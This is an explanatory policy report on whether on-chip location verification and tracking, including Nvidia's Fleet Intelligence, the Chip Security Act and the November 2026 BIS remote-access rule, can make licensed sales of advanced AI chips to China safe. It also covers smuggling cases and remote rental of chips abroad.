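# Does on-chip verification make it safe to sell advanced AI chips to rivals?

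## What is being sold, and what would make the sale safe?

On-chip verification means hardware, firmware or software, on a chip or its server, that lets an outsider check facts about the chip, such as its identity, location or use. Interest in it comes mostly from export control. The United States restricts sales to China of the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence, and since 2025 Congress has been working on bills that would add technical checks to such chips when they are exported. The same checks could also let a government permit sales to a rival state that it would otherwise refuse, on condition that it can confirm where the chips are or how their owner uses them. People disagree about whether that would make the sale safe, partly because they mean different things by "safe".

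Suppose the American company Nvidia sells tens of thousands of its H200 AI chips to a Chinese internet company under a US export licence. The buyer installs them in the data centre named in the licence. An outside server regularly sends each chip a signed message and times the reply, and the timing always fits the declared address. Nobody smuggles any of the chips, and over the next few months the company uses them to train one of the strongest AI models in China. Did the location check make the sale safer?

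In one respect it did, because the US government now has grounds to believe the chips have not gone elsewhere. But the model still exists, and the check would have given the same result if the chips had been switched on but idle for those months.

### The chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, carries out an enormous number of simple calculations at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor works quickly through a few streams of varied instructions. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that this is why accelerators suit AI so well. The design came from computer games, and Nvidia sold graphics chips for PCs before researchers found other uses for them. In 2012, a team at the University of Toronto used them to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph.

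An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding them. In training, the chips run examples through the model, measure the error, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat, over trillions of words for a large language model. Inference runs the finished model to answer users' questions and drive software agents. It can also generate training data for a company's next model, so a buyer that used its chips only for inference would still gain AI capability from them.

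Engineers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. An H200 can manage about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. By November 2026 several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of them, according to a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If one of those companies ran all its chips for 90 days and got 40 per cent of their top speed, a plausible share for a large run, the total would be

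10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The largest training runs had passed that threshold by 2025. A seller might try to control how much computation a buyer can put into training by limiting the number of chips, slowing them down or restricting how they work together. It could also keep a count of the total operations.

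Chips are easier to control than the other things that go into AI. Software and data can be copied at almost no cost, and a published method is available to everyone, but an accelerator is a physical object that has to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can make one. ABC News points to the billions of transistors on each chip, the specialised factories, and the dependence on scarce high-bandwidth memory. A single contractor, TSMC, makes Nvidia's H200s in Taiwan. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also controlled certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of it, including the weights provision, while tightening the controls on chips. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote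 Access* (2026) describes the change.

### US policy towards China, 2022 to December 2026

The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules and grants licences.

- October 2022: The Biden administration began to require licences for exports of certain advanced computing chips to China.
- October 2023 to summer 2025: Washington tightened the limits, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to fit under them. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.
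- December 2025: President Trump, who had met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in October, announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Blackwell, Nvidia's next and faster generation, stayed off limits.
- January 2026: BIS issued a rule under which it reviews applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. Beijing was less keen. In the same week Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips could not enter the country, according to Reuters reporting cited in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*.
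- July and August 2026: Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as recorded in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported, Beijing let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent.
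- 17 November 2026: Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.
- 19 November 2026: A new BIS rule on remote access took effect. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in third countries, and exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

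The remote-access rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 has a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

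Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the bills needed to be added to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

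None of this bans the H200 outright. Nvidia chose to stop shipping it, but the January rule still lets the company apply for licences. The AI Overwatch Act would add a congressional veto but still allow applications. The sale in the opening example therefore remains legally possible, though Nvidia was making no such sales at the start of December 2026.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A seller might consider a sale safe if the chips stay with the buyer and at the place named in the licence. Most proposals for on-chip verification set out to check this condition, which we can call custody. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires exported chips to carry a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a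 policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise assesses location verification as a way to enforce export controls against smugglers. The worry about smuggling is well founded. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. A year later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he insisted that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

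The seller might instead mean that nobody uses the chips for military or other forbidden purposes. The January rule excludes military end users, as Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out at a hearing that week. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told the same hearing that the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". Representative Jim Costa found the ban unconvincing given Beijing's policy of removing the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. Keeping the chips with the licensed buyer does not rule out military use, because the buyer may do military work itself or rent the chips to somebody who does. A House committee's report on the licensed sales highlighted four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed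 companies, according to *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle. Neither a company's place on that list nor a location check shows what any particular chip has computed.

In the most demanding sense, the sale is safe if it raises the rival's overall AI capability by no more than the seller will tolerate. This increase, or uplift, is the rival's capability with the sale minus what it would have been without it. This sense comes closest to the declared aim of the controls. Morrison Foerster describes US policy since October 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind frontier AI models "for military and civilian purposes". An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), presents the remote-access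 rule as a further step in limiting China's ability to train its best models on American chips. On that view, uplift includes gains in purely commercial Chinese models.

Uplift is hard to measure because it depends on what the buyer would have done without the sale, using domestic, rented or smuggled chips, and nobody observes that. How much uplift to tolerate is a political choice. Tolerating none would rule out nearly every sale, because buyers want chips in order to do something with them. The exception would be a sale that only replaced chips the buyer could have got anyway.

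In the opening example, the chips are where the licence puts them, so the sale passes on custody. If the model is an ordinary commercial product and the armed forces have no part in it, the sale also passes on forbidden uses. It still fails on capability if China could not have trained the model without the chips and that gain is more than Washington will accept. Better location checks would not change this result. The reply to a signed message shows that a particular chip is within a certain distance, whether the chip is training a frontier model or forecasting the weather. Locating it to a building rather than a country would improve the check on custody without showing how much capability China gained.

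Custody can also fail without much effect on China's national capability, for example if a thief steals a single server with eight chips in it.

Another reason custody matters less here than in the cases Congress designed the checks for is that the main transfer takes place at the sale. When Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia, the fear is that they will be moved to China, which a location check can detect. The Chip Security Act reflects this by requiring the mechanism to detect illegal diversion "to destinations of concern". An H200 sold under licence to a company in Beijing is already in a destination of concern. A precise enough check might still catch it moving from an approved company to a military laboratory across town.

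Custody still affects capability indirectly. A government that tries to limit uplift by capping the number of chips has to know that no uncounted ones are arriving, and one that relies on built-in limits has to know that the chips are still where it can inspect them. A location check could therefore be necessary for a safe sale but far from sufficient.

The policy debate has roughly three main camps. Sellers hold that American companies should supply the Chinese market. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026), and some Republicans add that sales keep China reliant on a second-tier American product. Opponents of any sale, including Pottinger, hold that advanced chips strengthen China's armed forces and AI companies whoever buys them. Scott took a similar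 position at a hearing on 3 December, saying of advanced chips bound for China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Supporters of conditional sale would allow it if the buyer accepts terms that the seller can enforce. Representative Bill Huizenga welcomed the January rule in that spirit, but warned that rules "are only as good as your willingness to enforce them". The rule's conditions were written ones, and the case for on-chip verification is that some of them could be built into the hardware instead.

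## What can on-chip verification establish today?

Engineers have got further with verifying location than with any other condition a seller might want to build into hardware. GPS suits data centres badly. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives it a precision of between 3 and 100 metres, but a data centre's walls can block the satellite signals, and an owner can fake them for as little as $200. Signals from phone masts or wifi routers can also be manipulated, and using them usually requires an extra antenna. IAPS prefers to time messages to and from the chip. This places a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but an owner cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because no message can travel faster than light.

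### From milliseconds to kilometres

The check needs a trusted computer in a known place, which researchers call a landmark server, and a secret key stored inside the chip. It has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
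4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from the chip rather than from another machine closer to the landmark.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond on the clock allows at most about 100 km:

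greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a landmark in Singapore gets its reply through fibre in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 km away. It could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or much of Sumatra, but not in mainland China, which is over 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point. A reply through fibre from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The true distance is probably well under 800 km, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. Radio links carry signals faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even if a cheat used them all the way, the chip would be at most 1,200 km from the landmark.

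Extra landmarks narrow the area. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore. If a second server there got a reply from the chip in 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 km of Kuala Lumpur and could not be in Singapore.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up beyond the physical limit. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be. If a reply took 60 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes all of China, and a regulator would want to know why replies from a chip supposedly in Malaysia had become so slow. But a slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, since a network fault could cause the same delay. IAPS therefore considers it easier to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country than to find a chip that could be anywhere,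 and recommends adding the easier check to chips soon.

A verifier can get tighter estimates of a chip's distance by assuming that messages travel at the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is well below the limit for fibre. But an owner with a private, uncongested line could then make the chip seem closer than it is.

None of this needs new hardware. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 dedicated landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is only about 8% of the value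 of the chips in the December 2025 smuggling case, which was $160 million.

The method works less well for a chip sold lawfully to a company in Beijing. Seoul is about 950 km from Beijing and about 870 km from Shanghai, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Seoul would not show which city the chip was in. To do better, the United States would need a landmark it could trust in or near Beijing. Even then, CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to reliably distinguish nearby data centres, so timing alone would probably not detect a move from an approved company to a military laboratory across town.

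The reading also doesn't show who is using the chip. An 8-millisecond reply from Malaysia looks the same whether the user is a local bank or a Chinese company renting the machines over the internet. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the check would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip". Burga offered this as a reassurance to customers, whose privacy it protects, but it also prevents the seller from learning what the chip is used for.

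### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a system of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as optional software for companies that operate large numbers of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that it tracks power use, temperature and physical location. The tool can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and unaltered, and it estimates location from server data and message delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors used as AI chips.

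On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia said that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these companies will have to use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records will feed BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chip models covered, and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also did not say how many of its chips are in use worldwide, so the share that the 100,000 represent is unknown.

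The requirement does not clearly cover licensed chips inside China. Nvidia directed it at neoclouds, whereas the first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, which are established internet companies. A Chinese start-up that rented out chips would be a neocloud outside the United States, but Nvidia has not said whether the requirement includes such firms. Also, according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports attestation, the signed self-reporting that the tool relies on, only on Blackwell and its successor Vera Rubin, which are both newer than the H200. The H100 demonstration used a chip of the same generation as the H200, so the obstacle is probably missing software support rather than the hardware. Still, Nvidia has not announced any location checks on the chips it sold to China under licence.

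The chip industry has disputed that compulsory tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a proposed tracking mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the proposal, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But Nvidia's decision on 30 November to require its own tool makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

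### How much smuggling there is

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 100,000 controlled chips reached China illegally in 2024. Mulligan says the figure could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, estimated that smuggled chips make up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models.

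Criminal cases provide more detail, but only about the schemes that investigators found. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Dorsey values the sales at $2.5 billion, about fifteen times the value of the December 2025 case. On 25 March the Justice Department announced charges over a plot to send China 600 restricted chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is more than $280,000 per chip, which would be a more normal price for an eight-chip server than for a single chip.

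Grunewald told Transformer how smugglers usually get chips into China. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A location check would make this riskier. Once the chips were running in China, they could not reply to the landmark servers quickly enough to seem to be in Malaysia. If their new owners cut them off from those servers, the missing replies would be a reason to investigate.

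Inspectors can miss things that a signed reply would reveal. In one case described by the Washington Examiner, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. Dummy servers might fool someone counting boxes, but they couldn't sign a challenge because they have no key. Huang told senators that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that Nvidia stopped selling to in June 2025, seemed not to want Nvidia's inspectors "to look at some of the boxes".

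On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he admitted to the Senate that smuggling was going on. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports Huang's view that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them to China. That could be true even if smuggling happens on a large scale, because smugglers often buy through intermediaries, and vetting the first buyer is then not enough.

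### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The bill's backers have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, a plan Beijing objected to in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). With Scott's endorsement on 3 December, the bill had a good chance of becoming law, but Congress had not yet enacted it.

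The details may still change. The fullest recent version is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the text that Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered for the defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be any of the following:

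- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another body that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks using a landmark server;
- anything else that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The bill could therefore take effect without any location checks on chips, though people often describe it as a tracking mandate. Rehman also sees a weakness in the audits. The bill requires only "periodic" ones, so an operator who knew when inspectors were due could move the evidence first.

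The bill covers export-controlled chips for AI data centres, including the H200 and Blackwell. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and any chip in the United States. The duties could fall on exporters and on designers such as Nvidia, but not on a contract manufacturer such as TSMC. The amendment says it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. A government would need some other authority to limit what a buyer's chips could do.

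Huizenga's June amendment is weaker than the March text in one respect. The March text required Commerce to write a rule making companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under the amendment, the rule "may" include that duty. Without it, a company might notice that a thousand of its chips had stopped responding, and BIS might not find out.

The bill would also take time to work. If Congress passes it in December 2026, the first requirements might not arrive until December 2027, and Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms could take about four years. Chips exported before then might never carry the checks, since a smuggler has no reason to install the software. BIS would have to follow up on the warnings. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the extra work to require ten more employees and cost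 $12 million up to 2031.

The bill covers exports to every foreign country, including H200s sold to China, although its mechanisms are aimed at diversion into countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. For the licensed sale to Beijing, the amendment's most useful provision may be the one that would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current end user of every exported chip. With such a record, officials could at least ask why a chip sold to one Chinese company had turned up at another, but they would still need an audit or an honest report to learn that it had moved.

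### What supporters expect from the checks

Most of the bill's supporters make limited claims about what it would do. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which endorses the bill, says it is meant to detect and prevent the smuggling of advanced chips to unauthorised countries and users. Dorsey calls location verification "an additional layer of accountability" and does not expect it to stop every smuggler.

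Supporters also hope that the checks will make some exports easier. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to international partners. Mulligan makes the same case for "swing states", countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. The argument is sound in these cases because the main worry is that the chips will be moved on to China, but it does not address the further risk that a Chinese customer will rent them where they are.

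Some politicians have made stronger claims. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that the Chip Security Act would help by "denying our adversaries access to computing power", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). That is reasonable if he meant smuggled chips, but it cannot be true of chips that Washington has agreed to sell to China. Dorsey says that American companies should not sell their most advanced technology to countries that hope to use it against the United States, and does not treat the bill as a reason for selling chips to China.

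Licensed sales could also reduce the need for the checks. Transformer expected looser controls on some Nvidia chips to reduce demand for smuggled chips, although Blackwell chips would still be worth smuggling because they are faster and banned. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access".

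The table lists facts a seller might want to know about an exported chip. "Checked now" means a commercial system already uses the chip to check the fact. "Prototypes only" means researchers have tested methods of checking it, but nobody uses them to enforce the terms of a chip sale.

| Fact | Status | What a check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the chip | Checked now | A signed reply identifies the chip. Fleet Intelligence supports this only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. |
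| Location | Checked now, for some chips | Reply times often show only the country, and at best an area about 32 km across or more. Nvidia has announced no such checks on licensed chips in China. |
| Owner | Not at all | The chip cannot show who owns it. Officials depend on sales records and site visits. |
| User | Not at all | The reply is the same whoever is using the chip, including a customer in another country. |
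| Amount of computation | Prototypes only | Power readings give the operator a rough idea, but outsiders get no count they can rely on. |
| Type of work | Prototypes only | Patterns in power use and activity can suggest whether a chip is training a model, if the operator cooperates. |
| Resulting model | Not at all | Neither a signed reply nor a power reading identifies the model that a chip helped to train. |

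## Why do critics say verified chips still strengthen a rival?

Many of the American politicians who want to track AI chips also want the United States to stop selling them to China. The two positions fit together. Tracking might catch smugglers, but a Chinese company can build strong AI models with chips that never leave the building named in the licence. Critics seldom set this objection out step by step, but it amounts to the following argument:

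1. A rival's AI capability depends on how much computing power it can use.
2. A licensed chip supplies computing power whether or not anyone tracks it.
3. Verification can change where chips go, but not what they yield once they are there.
4. A sale is safe only if it does not make the rival's AI stronger.
5. So verification cannot make the sale safe.

The claim about licensed chips is the hardest to dispute because there is already a clear example. According to a 2025 paper by the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with its V3 and R1 models, which it trained mostly on Nvidia chips that Chinese firms could buy legally. One of those chips, the H800, was on the market for nearly seven months before Washington blocked its sale. Location checks would have shown that the chips were in China, where their owners were allowed to keep them.

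The link between computing power and capability is looser. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But in July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with comparatively limited computing resources, released a model called Kimi K3 that came close to the leading American systems (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. Critics can accept both points, because their argument requires only that a company does better with more chips than with fewer, and a company that gets a lot out of a few chips would presumably get even more out of many.

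Supporters of conditional sale can more easily dispute the other two premises. Checks on a chip's identity and location do not affect its output, but engineers have proposed mechanisms that would slow a chip down or stop it. A government could also decide to accept some gain to the rival.

### Critics who support tracking

IFP makes the fullest case against sales. Its paper urged BIS to block a pending order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million H20 chips, worth more than $16 billion. Nvidia was going to ship the chips openly to well-known companies, so IFP objected to what the buyers could do with them, not to smuggling. The H20 is slow at training, but IFP said it was 20 per cent faster at inference than the H100, which Washington had already banned. Developers increasingly rely on inference to improve models through trial and error. IFP also pointed out that Nvidia could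 not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it made for China used factory capacity that could have supplied an American buyer.

The same paper recommends location checks. IFP wanted BIS to set tighter limits on exports of chips without them to countries suspected of being smuggling hotspots, to give manufacturers a reason to add the feature. It expected this to help American companies keep access to "allied or neutral countries", and did not suggest that checks would make sales to China acceptable. In a campaign against smuggling, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also cites official interest in location verification, and complains that "every chip sold to adversaries means one less chip for American firms".

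Mast and Scott, who both back the Chip Security Act, hold a similar view. In an April 2026 statement published by the House Intelligence Committee, Mast and the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, accused China of relying on smuggling, remote access and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They called for "ending Beijing's access to U.S. and allied technology". Of these three practices, a location check could detect only smuggling.

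According to Hendrix, at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Scott called it unacceptable that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, focused on the Chinese military, saying she had never met an American who thought it should be free to "use America's own AI technology against us". That remark alone would not rule out a sale that reliably excluded the military, but Warren attacked Huang's sales to China more generally.

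Raja Krishnamoorthi, another Democrat, gave a narrower reason for tracking chips. He told Reuters in 2025 that on-chip location verification was a creative idea worth exploring "to stop this smuggling".

A critic could also warn that governments will use tracking as an excuse for sales they ought to refuse. Few people seem to have said this publicly, perhaps because supporters of tracking have mostly presented it as a way to ease exports to friendly and neutral countries. But IFP notes a precedent in which BIS made location verification a condition of a special authorisation for foreign data centres, and a future administration could offer China similar terms.

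### Chips in one country, users in another

Remote access is the critics' clearest example. A developer in Beijing can rent servers in Malaysia, send code and data to them over the internet, and download the finished model. The chips stay in Malaysia, so they pass a location check.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company therefore needed a licence to send a restricted chip to Beijing, but generally not to rent a customer there remote access to the same chip.

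Moonshot's Kimi K3 model made this a political problem. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, part of Nvidia's banned Blackwell line, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". Kratsios considered this a breach of US export rules, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of distilling the American company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but offered no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

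Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that a company can do without many advanced chips if Kratsios was right about Thailand. If he was also right about distillation, Moonshot got part of the model's ability from a source that chip controls do not cover.

The legal position was also unclear. Selling Blackwell chips to Chinese firms was illegal, but renting them to those firms in Thailand or Malaysia was not, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's later claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. In August, BIS's enforcement staff began listing countries where black markets moved restricted chips into China and, separately, countries where Chinese firms used them remotely. Location checks would help against smuggling, but they would not detect remote use, because the chips stay where they are.

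Later reports about Moonshot illustrate the difference. Documents seen by Bloomberg described a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a working location check could have exposed those chips, probably 256 of them at the usual eight per server. Moonshot was also reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). A location check would have found nothing wrong there, however much time on the chips Moonshot bought.

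### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's new rule is meant to stop this. According to the rule's text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. BIS has traditionally regulated the movement of goods, and in August it was unclear whether it could regulate cloud contracts. The rule therefore attaches its licence requirement to the chips instead of the rental contracts.

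The threshold of 12 million units, or about 760 H200s, applies to the total that a data centre provides to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies to the combined total across linked data centres, which share resources and balance work between them, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading 2,000 chips over three connected buildings. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 90 days, 760 H200s could do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirteenth of what 10,000 could do. The rule appears to let a Chinese company rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for running finished models.

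Renting through a foreign subsidiary does not avoid the rule. It covers any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would therefore count as Chinese. A start-up that genuinely moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and left no parent company in China might not, although suppliers must also look into any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers.

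If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later wants to pass them to an operator that serves Chinese customers, the rule can also require a separate licence for the transfer, even if the current holder had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

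Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

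Location checks could help a lot with the licences covering these five countries, where the fear is that somebody will move the chips. They could do much less to enforce the limits on remote access. They might help confirm that a data centre still had the chips, which matters when officials are counting towards a threshold. But the replies would not show who the customer's parent company was, or whether the chips were running an exempt recommendation system or a new language model. For that, BIS needs rental contracts, billing records and ownership information.

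The early effects came through suppliers. Within days of the rule's announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing a CNBC story with two unnamed sources, reports that companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity was for Chinese firms. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Thousands of B300s came up for sale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, and China threatened countermeasures.

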